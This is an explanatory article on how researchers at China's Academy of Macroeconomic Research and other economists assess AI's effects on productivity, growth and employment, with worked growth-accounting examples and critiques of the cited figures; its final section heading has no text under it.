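# China's Academy of Macroeconomic Research on how AI affects growth and jobs

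## The Academy, its parent ministry and the growth policy it works within

The Chinese Academy of Macroeconomic Research (中国宏观经济研究院, "the Academy") is a government think tank under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the ministry that drafts China's five-year plans. Its researchers have joined a wide public debate in China about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth, jobs and incomes. Zhang Yansheng expects AI to bring new work, much as earlier upheavals did, but Gong Piming thinks that AI has already begun to displace people and that policy has fallen behind. Neither offers an economic model of the effect, so much of the interest in their views comes from how closely they work to the officials who write the plans.

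### The ministry and its research bodies

The NDRC began in November 1952 as the State Planning Commission, modelled on the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, and took its present name in 2003. People call it the "mini-state council" because its work spans the five-year plans, price policy, investment, large infrastructure, and industrial and regional strategy. One of its departments handles employment, income distribution and consumption. But the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security is responsible for the official catalogue of occupations and much of the practical work on AI and jobs.

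Among the Academy's institutes, the Institute of Economic System and Management has the clearest public position on AI and jobs. Gong, who works there, wrote an article on the subject for the newspaper *Study Times* in November 2025. The website Geopolitechs, which translated the article, describes the Academy as a national-level think tank under the NDRC.

Zhang has a background in a different area of economics. According to an older, undated CV on the website of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management (*张燕生简历*), he worked on international finance and trade at the NDRC's Institute of Foreign Economic Research from 1996. That background probably helps explain why he uses China's entry into the World Trade Organization as the precedent for AI.

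The ministry's institutes were interested in new technology before generative AI. Wang Changlin headed the NDRC's institute for industrial and technological economics in 2014. *王昌林简历*, a CV from China's patent office (CNIPA), lists among his projects a study of how a "third industrial revolution" would affect Chinese industry.

The Academy is one of many bodies attached to the NDRC, so a study from the ministry is not necessarily the Academy's. The others include the State Information Center, a policy think tank that dates from 1987 and sponsors a national network of economic data, and the Innovation-Driven Development Center, which is also the NDRC's centre for research on the digital economy. The ministry also has a price monitoring centre, a publishing house and several journals.

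The China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a well-known think tank with close ties to senior policymakers and retired ministerial officials, used to answer to the NDRC. It now answers to the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, according to Caixin's *China Moves Powerful Think Tank Under State Academy Amid Reform Push* (2026), so older directories that list it under the NDRC are out of date.

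The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which is easy to confuse with the Academy, is a separate and much broader institution directly under the State Council (China's cabinet). Its best-known contributor to the debate on AI and work is the labour economist Cai Fang, a former vice-president. Economists at Peking University also take part in this debate. Neither institution belongs to the NDRC, and their estimates are not the Academy's.

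### How the research reaches officials and the public

Some of the Academy's influence doesn't appear under its name, because its staff help draft documents for others. Wang Yiming was once both a researcher at the Academy and deputy secretary-general of the NDRC. According to his undated CV, Tsinghua SEM's *简历*, he did preparatory research for national medium- and long-term plans and helped draft documents for the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting at which the leadership sets economic policy for the coming year. Zhang worked on research for the tenth, eleventh and twelfth five-year plans, and in November 2008 lectured to a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Wang Changlin contributed to plans and leaders' speeches.

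All three careers predate the current wave of AI. They show that ideas from the ministry's researchers can reach the leadership's documents. It is much harder to tell from outside whether anything the Academy has written on AI and jobs has done so.

The ministry also formally judges the research through awards. The NDRC's *2017年度国家发展和改革委员会优秀研究成果获奖名单* (2018) lists a first prize for the Academy's study of supply-side structural reform, the leadership's main economic programme at the time. Gong's institute took a second prize for work on why reforms designed at the top stall before they take effect locally. These awards suggest that the ministry wants its researchers to provide theory for policies the leadership has already adopted and to diagnose why policies are not working.

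The public sees the Academy's work in newspaper articles, journal papers and conference remarks. *Study Times* is a good place to reach officials because its publisher is the Party School of the Central Committee, which *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) describes as the leading institution for training senior Party and government officials. Zhang spoke to a business audience on 4 December 2026, at a conference for listed companies in Hefei. The reporter Zhao Linan wrote up his remarks the same day for *National Business Daily*, the newspaper that hosted the conference. The article's headline, *AI是“抢饭碗”还是“加饭碗”？* (Zhao, 2026), translates as "Is AI snatching rice bowls or adding them?"

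Strictly speaking, none of this is an official NDRC position. Gong's article carries a personal byline and the name of an institute, and it does not commit the ministry to anything. Publication in a Party School newspaper does not make it official, since Cai Fang, who does not work for the NDRC, published his own proposals on the front page of the same paper in June 2026. An official position would appear, for example, in a notice from the commission, a statement by one of its officials in that capacity, or a document from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council with instructions for ministries.

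A signed article by an Academy researcher is best read as one economist's analysis within limits the leadership has set, not as outside criticism. Gong, for example, starts from a decision of the Central Committee and builds the recommendations around AI Plus, the government's programme to spread AI through the economy. A researcher in this position can draw officials' attention to a problem and propose remedies, but is unlikely to question whether China should adopt AI quickly.

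### New quality productive forces

Those limits come largely from the slogan "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), which Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, introduced in 2023. It is now the Party's standard name for growth driven by technological breakthroughs. "Productive forces" is Marx's term for a society's workers, their tools and machines, and the materials they work on.

Hu's *An Analysis of the Subjects of Developing New Quality Productive Forces* opens with the standard definition. New quality productive forces are advanced productive forces that arise from revolutionary breakthroughs in technology, innovative ways of allocating factors of production, and the deep upgrading of industry. They consist of a leap in the quality of workers, tools and materials, and a better combination of the three. Their core indicator is a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the part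 of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain.

The same elements now appear in an official text of the highest rank, the joint opinions of the Central Committee and the State Council on developing new quality productive forces. Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026) gives the full text, with a release date of 9 October 2026. Although the English translation is "opinions", a Chinese government document of this type is an instruction to every region and department. The general requirements at the start make a large rise in TFP the "core marker" (核心标志) of the effort but set no figure for it.

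Nineteen measures follow, under five kinds of innovation: science and technology, industry, the mode of development (mostly green policy), institutions and the handling of talent. Under the tenth measure, AI Plus, the government is to transform traditional industries with AI and promote "intelligent terminals" such as connected cars, AI phones and humanoid robots. It is also to secure the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, and to set up national bases where industries can test AI applications before using them at scale. Finally, it is to create a system to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, with the stated aim of keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable.

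The word for employment (就业) does not appear in the nineteen measures or the surrounding text. The measures discuss workers as talent to be trained. Universities are to adjust their courses to industry's needs, vocational education is to improve, and a system of lifelong skills training is to be set up. Salaries are mentioned only for universities, research institutes and scientific staff. The passages closest to a concern about disruption are the principle of building the new before breaking the old and the warnings against speculative bubbles and the hollowing-out of industry. Officials who cause heavy losses by rushing into blind investment are to be held accountable.

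The final section of the opinions makes the Academy's parent ministry, the NDRC, jointly responsible with the office of the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission for coordinating theoretical research, strategic planning, monitoring and evaluation on new quality productive forces. The ministry therefore shares responsibility for working out what these forces are and for checking whether China is developing them.

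### What the core indicator measures

TFP comes from growth accounting, a method that the American economist Robert Solow made standard in the 1950s, and it sits a little oddly beside Marx's vocabulary. The method splits the growth of output into contributions:

output growth = TFP growth + *a* × capital growth + (1 − *a*) × labour growth

Here *a* is the weight of capital. Economists usually set it to capital's share of national income, assuming that capital and labour each earn roughly what they add to output. Statisticians can estimate the growth of output, capital and labour, but they can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the part of output growth that capital and labour don't account for.

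Suppose, using invented figures, that output grows by 5% in a year, capital grows by 6%, labour shrinks by 0.5% and *a* is 0.5. Capital contributes 0.5 × 6 = 3 percentage points and labour contributes 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 points, so TFP growth is 5 − 3 + 0.25 = 2.25%.

Labour productivity is a simpler measure, output per worker. In the same illustration output is up 5% and the number of workers is down 0.5%, so labour productivity rises by about 5.5%. The gap between 2.25% and 5.5% is the effect of more capital per worker:

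labour productivity growth = TFP growth + *a* × (capital growth − labour growth) = 2.25 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 5.5

The Party's reason for choosing TFP is therefore fairly clear. A country can raise output, and output per worker, for a long time by building more factories. If it wants to stop relying on that, it needs an indicator that extra factories do not raise by themselves. Hu describes the problem as a contradiction between growth driven by factors of production and the demands of growth driven by innovation. The three origins in the official definition also fit this choice, because better technology, better allocation of resources and a shift towards more productive industries would all show up in the remainder.

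A company that fills a warehouse with robots will almost automatically raise its output per worker. It raises TFP only if it gets more out of all its inputs combined, including the cost of the robots. Similarly, a boom in AI data centres could lift China's GDP and labour productivity for some years while doing little for TFP, the core indicator.

TFP estimates are also uncertain. In the illustration, TFP growth is 2.9% if *a* is 0.4 and 1.6% if *a* is 0.6, for the same economy. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, it includes errors in measuring the capital stock and the effect of factories standing idle in a bad year. Any figure an official reports for how much AI has raised TFP is therefore an estimate that involves a good deal of judgement.

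The larger problem for anyone interested in jobs is that TFP growth is compatible with almost any path of employment. In the earlier illustration, if labour falls by 2% instead of 0.5% while TFP growth stays at 2.25% and capital growth at 6%, output growth slips to 4.25% and labour productivity growth rises to about 6.25%. The economy loses four times as large a share of its jobs, but the core indicator, TFP growth, is unchanged.

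Employment growth roughly equals output growth minus labour productivity growth. If AI raises labour productivity by 5.5% a year, output has to grow faster than 5.5% for the number of jobs to rise. Optimists and pessimists about AI and work disagree mostly about whether demand will grow that fast, and in which industries, which can't be determined from this arithmetic alone.

The State Council General Office addressed that problem separately, in guidelines on AI and employment-friendly development published on 23 October 2026, two weeks after the opinions on productive forces. Guo Jinhui (2026) of the business news outlet Yicai, in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？*, summarises their aim as increasing the jobs that AI creates and slowing the replacement of people by machines. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, finds the guidelines unusually cautious about the pace of adoption in labour-intensive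 industries, but still judges the state to be strongly in favour of spreading the technology.

In Chinese policy, AI is first a source of productivity, and employment is a condition to be managed along the way. The Academy's researchers also put productivity before employment. Even Gong, the more worried of the two, calls in a single paragraph for the government to carry out AI Plus in depth and to calibrate how far factories automate.

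## The view that higher productivity will create more jobs

Zhang Yansheng, a researcher at the Academy, responds to fears of job losses by comparing AI with China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 11 December 2001. For years before China joined, people worried about which industries could withstand foreign competition, especially farming, banking and car-making. According to Zhao, who reported Zhang's remarks in Hefei, Zhang recalled that GDP and total factor productivity (TFP, the core indicator) rose after 2002, and that companies' profit margins, capital turnover and leverage improved. Employment grew instead of shrinking because efficiency rose at every level, from the single firm to the whole economy. Zhang expects AI to affect jobs in the same way, with new ones coming from a more developed industrial structure and a larger service sector.

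The press report gives no figures for this, either for the years after 2001 or for AI. It also doesn't explain how greater efficiency at a firm leads to hiring. Economists usually argue that a firm that needs less labour for each unit of output can lower its prices or keep a larger profit. Lower prices leave customers with money to buy more of the same product or something else, and profits can pay for expansion. Firms then hire people to produce the extra goods and services that machines can't.

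Peng Wensheng (2026), a former head of the research institute of the investment bank CICC, gives an example of this in *AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧* ("AI is not a bubble, and jobs are no great worry either"). Suppose one worker can tend two machines, so a factory with four machines employs two people. If better technology doubles productivity, so that one worker can tend four machines, the factory needs only one worker. If demand also doubles and the factory runs eight machines, it needs two workers again. Employment would rise above its original level only if demand more than doubled.

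Zhang's optimism is also conditional. The panel had discussed a livestock business that used AI to cut its workforce sharply, which worried the workers. According to a second report by Zhao, Zhang replied that the outcome depends on whether China can move resources efficiently to better uses, improve education and training, and keep innovating. "Our fate depends on ourselves," Zhang said. These conditions are sensible, but they make the forecast hard to test, since anyone could blame a bad outcome on a failure to meet them.

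### How good a precedent is the WTO?

Zhang is right that productivity and employment both rose after 2001. In a 2012 study of Chinese manufacturers, Loren Brandt, Johannes Van Biesebroeck and Yifan Zhang estimated that TFP at existing firms grew by 2.85% a year between 1998 and 2007, measured on gross output. TFP grew faster across whole industries, largely because new firms replaced weaker ones. Total employment rose from about 728 million in 2001 to 753 million in 2007, according to official statistics.

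That is a gain of 25 million jobs over six years, or less than 0.6% a year, while the economy was growing by about 11% a year. Almost all of that economic growth came from higher output per worker. The larger change was in where people worked. Farming lost about 57 million workers, while industry and construction gained about 40 million and services about 42 million. WTO entry wasn't the only cause of this shift either, because China also had a housing boom in those years and was still feeling the effects of a drastic restructuring of state firms.

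Foreign demand and surplus rural labour made it easy for China to absorb workers then. The dollar value of China's exports more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2007, and foreign customers could keep buying regardless of what happened to Chinese wages. In the countryside, many people could leave the farms with little loss of output and take factory jobs that they could learn quickly.

Foreign demand has a counterpart today. Chong Quan, a former trade negotiator at the Ministry of Commerce, told the Hefei conference that AI had set off a new wave of Chinese exports, including memory chips, server parts, transformers and cables, according to a round-up by Zhang Huaishui (2026), another reporter at *National Business Daily*. Official figures support this. Exports of electronic components rose by 70% in the first three quarters of 2026 and those of wires and cables by 25.3%, as CCTV News reported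 in October (2026). But the orders go to the industries that make equipment for AI, and do not directly benefit a call centre or a livestock farm that uses AI to employ fewer people.

A counterpart to the surplus farm workers is harder to find. Migrants who left smallholdings for factories usually moved to more productive work, but someone who loses an office job to AI was already doing fairly productive work and could easily end up in something worse. WTO entry also gave the world's buyers better access to Chinese labour, whereas AI gives Chinese employers an alternative to it. This seems to me the weakest point of the analogy, and Zhang does not address it in the reported remarks.

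### What the NDRC's growth figures cover

At a press conference on 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi called AI a surging source of power for the economy. He said that "related industries", which he did not name, were growing by more than 30% in the first half of the year (Wang Huancheng, *Securities Times*, 2026).

They were probably a small group of manufacturers. Two weeks earlier, CCTV News (2026), in *AI为经济增长不断“上分”*, used almost the same wording about value added in AI-related industries "such as" integrated circuits and smart in-vehicle equipment. Broader categories grew much more slowly over the same six months. High-tech manufacturing grew by 13.3% and digital product manufacturing by 12.3% (National Bureau of Statistics, 国家统计局, 2026), while GDP grew by 4.7%.

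How much an industry adds to economic growth depends on its size as well as its growth rate. A hypothetical industry that makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 30% would add only 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. Chipmakers can also boom without the firms that buy their chips becoming more productive.

Jiang also cited an estimate that building China's computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in 2026–2030. The spokesman attributed the estimate to "relevant institutions", so it may not be the ministry's own figure. It measures spending on AI, not the resulting economic gains.

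Neither the Academy nor the NDRC appears to have published an estimate of AI's effect on GDP or TFP. The estimates in circulation come from other economists, and they measure different things:

| Source of the estimate | Effect on annual growth, in percentage points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Lu Zhe | 0.3 to 0.5 | growth of China's AI industries, their suppliers and customers, and exports, 2025–2026 |
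| Daron Acemoglu | 0.07 | efficiency gains, task by task, over ten years |
| Philippe Aghion | 0.68 | efficiency gains, task by task |
| Philippe Aghion | 0.8 to 1.3 | comparison with electricity and information technology |
| CICC's research institute | 0.8 | efficiency gains in China, by type of ability, over ten years |

Lu Zhe (2026) published the first in a Caixin column, *AI如何拉动中国经济？*, and Peng collects the others. Acemoglu's and Aghion's estimates differ tenfold even though both start from tasks, so picking one number settles little.

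### From a faster task to a more productive country

Zhang moves easily from efficient firms to an efficient economy. Yang Rudai, an economist at Peking University, thinks this step often fails, as does an earlier one. Yang (2026) argues this in *深入挖掘人工智能驱动的生产率增长潜力*, an article for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Yang is broadly hopeful about AI, so the article is a useful check on the optimistic case from within official debate.

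AI first speeds up particular tasks. But a firm's work passes through connected stages, so speeding up one task may only shift the delay to another stage. If an engineer can draft a design in an hour instead of a day, but the design then waits two weeks for approval, the customer will hardly notice. The firm has to change its processes, mix of skills and management before it sees much benefit. Until then, its measured productivity may barely change, because it has already paid for hardware and models. Yang compares this with the early decades of computers, when economists were puzzled that rapid technical progress did not show up in productivity statistics, and attributes most of that discrepancy to delay.

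Gains at some firms also may not add up to a large national gain. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each, and output per worker is 100 at the stronger firm and 50 at the weaker one, for an average of 75. If AI raises the stronger firm's output per worker to 150 and nobody changes jobs, the average rises to 100. If half of the weaker firm's workers then move to the stronger firm and are just as productive as the workers there, the average rises to 125, so the move accounts for half of the total gain.

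Yang describes several things that prevent such moves in China. Local governments protect their own companies, sometimes covertly, and unprofitable "zombie" firms hold on to land, capital and workers. Data stay in silos, and computing power and green electricity do not flow freely between regions. This part of the argument fits the WTO years well, since Brandt and colleagues found that much of the productivity growth came from new firms replacing weak ones. But workers lose their jobs when weak firms close, and they may not find better ones until later, or at all.

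Finally, the extra output needs buyers. Yang warns that new jobs will not automatically offset those replaced, and that the result could be "jobless growth". Many companies currently use AI mainly to save on labour. Yang cites a survey of nearly 130 Chinese entrepreneurs in which almost 70% saw lower costs and higher efficiency as AI's greatest value. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut labour costs, they may end up in a price war that leaves none of them better off. Yang would rather see firms use AI to improve quality and create new products. Cai Fang (2025) similarly argues in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* that using less labour is not the only way to raise productivity.

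Zhang's three conditions overlap with Yang's on skills, innovation and moving resources. But all three concern supply and leave out demand, perhaps because foreign customers provided so much of it after 2001.

### Can job losses feed on themselves?

The pessimists' case rests mainly on weak demand. Farquharson finds that Chinese economists disagree about whether AI will create enough jobs in the long run, but nearly all agree that it will hurt employment and incomes in the near term. Many fear a vicious circle in which companies with weak sales and thin margins use AI to cut their wage bills. This may make sense for each company, but the workers who lose out spend less, which reduces sales at other companies and gives them more reason to replace workers too.

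Whether the circle starts depends on what happens to the money firms save. Suppose firms cut wages by 100 billion yuan and the affected workers reduce their spending by 80 billion. If the savings become profits and the owners spend or invest only 50 billion of them, demand falls by 30 billion and the circle starts. If firms instead invest all 100 billion in China, or pass it on through lower prices and customers spend what they save, demand rises by 20 billion.

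Household demand in China was not strong in 2026. Retail sales of goods and services rose only 2.6% in the first seven months, according to the statistics bureau's briefing in *7月份我国数字产品制造业表现亮眼* (2026). Sales of services rose 5%, which is mildly encouraging for Zhang's hope that services will provide the new jobs. Industrial growth was very uneven. The electronics industry alone provided 43.7% of it in July, according to the bureau's figures.

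Peng gives the fullest version of the optimists' reply. Higher efficiency lowers costs and raises incomes, and people spend the extra income on things that other people make. Ageing also helps, because when a shortage of workers pushes up wages, robots fill vacancies without displacing anyone. Robots do displace workers when better technology makes them cheaper. Both are happening in China, and Peng thinks AI is arriving at a fairly good moment because the supply of labour is shrinking.

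Peng also argues that technology can open work to people with fewer skills. Satellite navigation allowed people to drive for a living without spending years learning a city's streets, and AI may let one person run a business that used to need a team. The downside is that more people move from fixed employment to gig work.

Another of Peng's arguments is less reassuring. China overtook the United States in robots per manufacturing worker in 2020, even though robots cost about the same everywhere and China's far lower wages should make employers slower to replace people. Peng attributes this to the scale of Chinese industry, which makes robots cheaper to service and run. The same advantage could apply to AI.

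The reply describes the conditions under which the vicious circle would not start, chiefly that the gains reach people or firms who will spend them, but I don't think it refutes the vicious circle. Peng concludes that whether there will be mass unemployment remains an open question, and that the answer depends partly on how much AI raises growth overall.

### Fewer workers without more unemployment

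Employment rises only if output grows faster than labour productivity, so even strong growth would not guarantee more jobs. The growth estimates above therefore don't show whether employment will rise or fall.

Yang reports that labour productivity grew by an average of 6.0% a year in 2021–2025, 0.6 points faster than the economy. Output growth was therefore about 5.4%, and:

employment growth ≈ 5.4 − 6.0 = −0.6% a year

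That is a fall of nearly 3% over five years. Total employment in the official headcount fell at a similar rate, from about 751 million at the end of 2020 to 734 million at the end of 2024, or about 0.55% a year. Urban employment rose by about 11 million over those four years, but rural employment fell by 27 million.

Employment can fall without unemployment rising, because unemployment counts only people who want a job and can't find one. In a labour force of 1,000 people, of whom 950 have jobs, unemployment is 5%. If 30 more people retire than start work, the labour force falls to 970. If the number of jobs also falls by 3%, to about 922, unemployment is still 5%. China is in roughly this position, because the very large generation born in the 1960s is retiring and much smaller generations are entering work. Average urban unemployment was between 5% and 6% in each year from 2021 to 2024.

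The totals can still hide large mismatches between workers and jobs, because a farmer's retirement in Henan does not create an opening for a graduate in Shanghai who has lost a job to AI.

The plan for 2026–2030 aims for labour productivity to grow faster than GDP. By the same arithmetic, China can meet that aim only if total employment falls. In an ageing country, this mostly reflects a realistic expectation that workers will retire, though the gradual rise in the retirement age that began in 2025 will slow the decline. But as long as output holds up, output per worker rises whether a worker retires or loses a job to a machine and never works again. If AI created so many jobs that total employment rose, China would miss the target.

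Zhang's promise of more jobs could mean that there will be enough new jobs for the people who still want one. That claim is more modest and more plausible than a claim that the total number of workers will rise, which can't happen if the plan meets its own goals.

Yang points to another goal in the same plan, that pay should rise in step with labour productivity. This matters for the vicious circle because if pay per worker, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 6.0% a year in 2021–2025 while the number of workers fell by 0.6% a year, total pay would have grown by about 5.4% a year, as fast as the economy. Workers as a group could then have kept buying the same share of the country's output, even with fewer of them. At present, though, Yang finds that the gains from AI go mostly to leading companies, platforms and some highly skilled workers.

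## The view that displacement has begun and policy lags behind it

In a *Study Times* article of 14 November 2025, Gong Piming argues that AI is already replacing workers in some places and that the replacement is spreading. The article appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. Gong also expects AI to create jobs, but is less confident than Zhang that workers can move into them smoothly, and thinks the government is poorly prepared to help. The article gives no estimate of how many Chinese workers AI has displaced.

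### Why office workers are exposed too

Earlier automation was limited to standardised tasks, such as repeating one welding movement or applying fixed payroll rules. Gong argues that generative AI can also understand and reason, so it can do work that nobody has reduced to rules, such as drafting a report or answering an unusual complaint.

Gong expects AI to affect assembly-line workers, software engineers, customer service staff, clerical assistants and junior accountants first. Assembly-line workers mostly compete with robots, which a factory has to buy and install one by one, while the others compete with software that a company can give to every office at once.

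Gong worries more that substitution is spreading from low-skilled to mid- and high-skilled occupations. Workers could once protect themselves from machines by getting more education and moving into office work. That is less reliable if AI does the junior office work, and graduates may also lose the first jobs where they would have learned the harder parts of a profession.

Research on exposure supports Gong's point that skilled workers are at risk. Jia and Du found in a 2024 survey that professionals were more exposed than factory workers. The 2025 review *人工智能时代劳动力市场理论与结构计量研究*, by Yi, Lin and colleagues, cites a study in which AI could affect at least half of the tasks in more than half of all occupations, with higher exposure in better-paid ones. If so, high-skilled workers may have been among the most exposed to generative AI from the start.

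But exposure measures only what AI could do. Li and Wang (2026) point out in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* that the effect on inequality depends on whether firms adopt the technology and whether it replaces or assists the people who use it.

Theory gives some support to the claim that this wave of automation is different. In the standard economic model, machines take over old tasks while people move to newly invented ones. Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, add AI's ability to teach itself to this model and find a harsher expected effect on jobs. This is probably because an AI that keeps learning can take over the new tasks too, before they have absorbed many workers. The result comes from a model, so it doesn't show whether such displacement has begun in China.

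### Where Gong thinks policy has fallen behind

Gong says that the law, risk monitoring and education are lagging. The usual legal tests of who counts as an employee fit platform work badly. A courier may take orders from an app all day without a standard employment contract, which leaves gaps in social security and accident protection. Algorithms are also used to set the pace of work and rate performance, and there are still few rules on whether this is done fairly.

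The law is partly prepared for AI, however. Geopolitechs notes that Beijing's labour arbitration authority published cases in 2025 in which replacing a role with AI did not count as a "material change in objective circumstances", which Chinese employers can sometimes use as grounds for ending a contract. The cases give some protection to workers with standard contracts, but much less to the platform workers who concern Gong.

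Gong finds that China lacks a mature system for tracking which jobs AI is displacing and which skills are becoming obsolete. Departments also coordinate poorly. One might know about layoffs and another about training places, with neither able to act before unemployment sets in. The lack of a mature tracking system also weakens Gong's case, because such a system would show how far displacement has gone.

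In education, universities update their courses slowly, vocational training reaches too few people and is poorly targeted, and China has no effective system of lifelong learning. This leads to structural unemployment, in which jobs go unfilled while people are out of work because their skills don't match the vacancies. Gong's remedies follow closely from these three lags.

Geopolitechs files the article under the view that AI's impact on jobs is "severe and inevitable", and attributes to it the phrase "real and substantial" as a description of that impact. The phrase does not appear in the accompanying translation. There, Gong describes a "dual effect" of job substitution and creation, and writes that substitution has begun to emerge "locally". The article would fit at least as well under the website's next heading, for people who think substitution and creation coexist.

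### What the borrowed numbers measure

Most of Gong's figures come from other organisations. The most prominent are the World Economic Forum's forecasts that the world will gain 170 million jobs by 2030 and lose 92 million. The Forum surveyed employers about several global trends, including ageing and the green transition as well as technology. Its figures for AI and data processing alone, which Xinhua's *China Seeks to Cushion AI Impact on Jobs, Build Talent Strength* (2026) reports, are far smaller:

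| Jobs worldwide by 2030, in millions | Created | Displaced | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trends | 170 | 92 | 78 |
| AI and data processing | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Gong accurately attributes the 170 million jobs to technology and macroeconomic changes together, but uses the totals to illustrate what AI creates and destroys. The totals overstate both. They also make the balance look better than it is, because all the trends together create about 1.8 jobs for each one lost, compared with about 1.2 for AI and data processing. The net gain from AI and data processing is 2 million jobs worldwide, which is close to zero, and a small error in the forecast of jobs created or lost could turn it into a loss. Employers' expectations about the world are also weak evidence about layoffs in China.

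Gong's robot figure is a count of machines installed rather than jobs lost. The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as a decade earlier. China installed over half of them, so the figure is relevant to Chinese factories. But some robots replace older robots, and others do jobs that employers struggle to fill as the workforce ages. Annual installations had passed 500,000 by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and have changed little since. The doubling is therefore evidence of an older wave of automation and provides almost no evidence about generative AI.

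On new jobs, Gong cites the human resources ministry for a shortage of more than 5 million AI professionals and a ratio of one candidate to ten openings. These figures imply about 5.6 million openings and 560,000 candidates. Huanqiu's *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026) quotes market data with only 3.5 openings per candidate. With the same number of candidates, the shortage would be about 1.4 million, so the estimate depends heavily on who counts as an AI professional. A shortage of engineers also does little for a laid-off customer service worker who can't become one.

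Gong also mentions 42 proposed new occupations, which the ministry put out for consultation in May 2025. According to Xinhua, the ministry has recognised 72 new occupations in five years, more than 20 of them directly tied to AI, and each should provide 300,000 to 500,000 jobs in its early stages. Twenty such occupations would provide 6 to 10 million jobs, but this is a projection, and some of the jobs may be old ones with new titles. The new jobs may also be short-lived. Li Chang'an (2026), in *以系统治理应对AI就业影响*, warns that even AI data labelling, itself a new occupation, could change as the technology matures.

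### Signs of displacement in China

The labour economist Cai Fang told the Bund Summit in October 2026 that AI's shock to employment had not yet reached macroeconomic data, in China or globally. But he saw early signs in some hiring data and within firms, Qi Ning (2026) reports in *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显*. Cai called this a brief quiet period in which to prepare. His remarks support Gong's claim that substitution has begun locally, though the report doesn't include the hiring figures.

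It would make sense for hiring to change first. A company that needs fewer junior staff can stop recruiting them without dismissing anyone, and the graduates it doesn't hire may find other work, stay in education or become unemployed without any statistic recording AI as the reason. Miao Yanliang, chief economist of CICC, described a similar pattern in September. In Jiemian's *AI尚未表现为大规模存量就业替代* (2026), Miao sees no clear effect on the labour market as a whole, but finds that starting a career is becoming harder for some groups in highly exposed industries.

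In November, Cai proposed in *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* (2026) a rough way to track job destruction. China publishes the number of "new urban jobs" each year and the change in total urban employment. The difference between the two is a proxy for jobs destroyed. Cai finds that job creation has been fairly stable for more than a decade while destruction has risen, and attributes the rise to automation, changes in industry and other causes.

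Official figures for recent years show how hard it would be to find AI in this measure:

| | New urban jobs (millions) | Change in urban employment (millions) | Implied job destruction (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.1 | −8.4 | 20.5 |
| 2023 | 12.4 | +11.0 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 12.6 | +3.1 | 9.4 |

The huge figure for 2022 reflects a year of pandemic lockdowns, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. Swings this large could easily hide a million jobs lost to AI. The measure may be useful over a decade, but it can't confirm or refute Gong's diagnosis for 2025.

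China's weak job market also has possible explanations other than AI. Cai told He Xin (2026), in *“有活没人干、有人没活干”不能都怪AI*, that AI was not the largest source of shock to employment. Carol Yang reports in *AI ‘collusion’ forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots* that Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist of the International Labour Organization (ILO), attributes young people's difficulties mostly to the economic slowdown.

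Mo Rong, who heads a research institute on labour and social security, is more openly optimistic. Two days after Gong's article, *Qiushi* published one in which Mo described the substitution effect as limited. Huanqiu's *无人驾驶就业创造效应显著* (2025) summarises Mo's article and adds that demand for AI-related posts rose by more than 100% in the first eight months of 2025, according to the institute's monitoring of job advertisements in 300 cities. Without the starting number, we can't tell how many job losses this growth could offset.

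*人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳* (2024), by Peng Shuhong, an economist in Jiangxi, complicates Gong's account without quite contradicting it. Peng used the annual reports of Chinese listed companies to measure their use of AI. He found that companies using AI employed more people, mainly because they became more productive and expanded, but only where lower prices brought in many more customers and the technology suited the business. Companies in the same industry that did not use AI lost staff. Workers can therefore lose jobs because of AI at firms that do not use it, and a survey of AI users alone would miss those losses.

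Gong also writes that exposure to AI is worsening the mismatch between workers and jobs. Zhang and Li (2025), in *How is AI reshaping the employment market?*, find that mismatches have worsened in China's labour market as a whole. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, the fit between workers' education and their jobs has unexpectedly shown signs of improvement. This counts against Gong's claim, although the fit could improve among people in work even if employers were hiring fewer people.

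### Why job losses may come before productivity gains

In October, Cai also argued that firms may cut jobs before AI raises their productivity. Cai cited research suggesting that AI's effect on labour productivity follows a J-curve, with a dip or a flat stretch before the rise. Cai and Yang Rudai both argue that speeding up one stage of a firm's work may not raise its overall productivity at first. Cai adds that the firm may already have cut staff at that stage.

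Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 1,000 units, or 10 each. It replaces 10 customer service workers with AI, but the system makes mistakes that other staff have to correct, so output falls to 880 units, or about 9.8 for each of the remaining 90 workers. Two years later the firm has reorganised around AI and makes 1,080 units, or 12 per worker. If cheaper products eventually raise sales to 1,300 units, the firm needs about 108 workers, more than it started with. An economist who looked only at the start and end would see higher productivity and more jobs, as in Zhang's account of WTO entry, but would miss that 10 people lost their jobs two years before the firm had any gain to share.

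Cai thinks the worst case is that the economy gets stuck in the dip, because job losses and weak demand reinforce each other and hold back the rise in productivity. Yang Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a related result in *人工智能、劳动力市场摩擦与货币政策“稳就业”调控效应*, using a model of the whole economy. In their model, AI replaces workers at once, but the extra income that would create new jobs arrives late, so employment falls in the short run. Growth and investment are high, but consumption is low.

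If Cai is right, Gong can be correct about displacement even though productivity statistics show little effect from AI. Officials would also be wrong to wait for a clear rise in productivity before preparing for job losses.

### When AI becomes cheaper than workers

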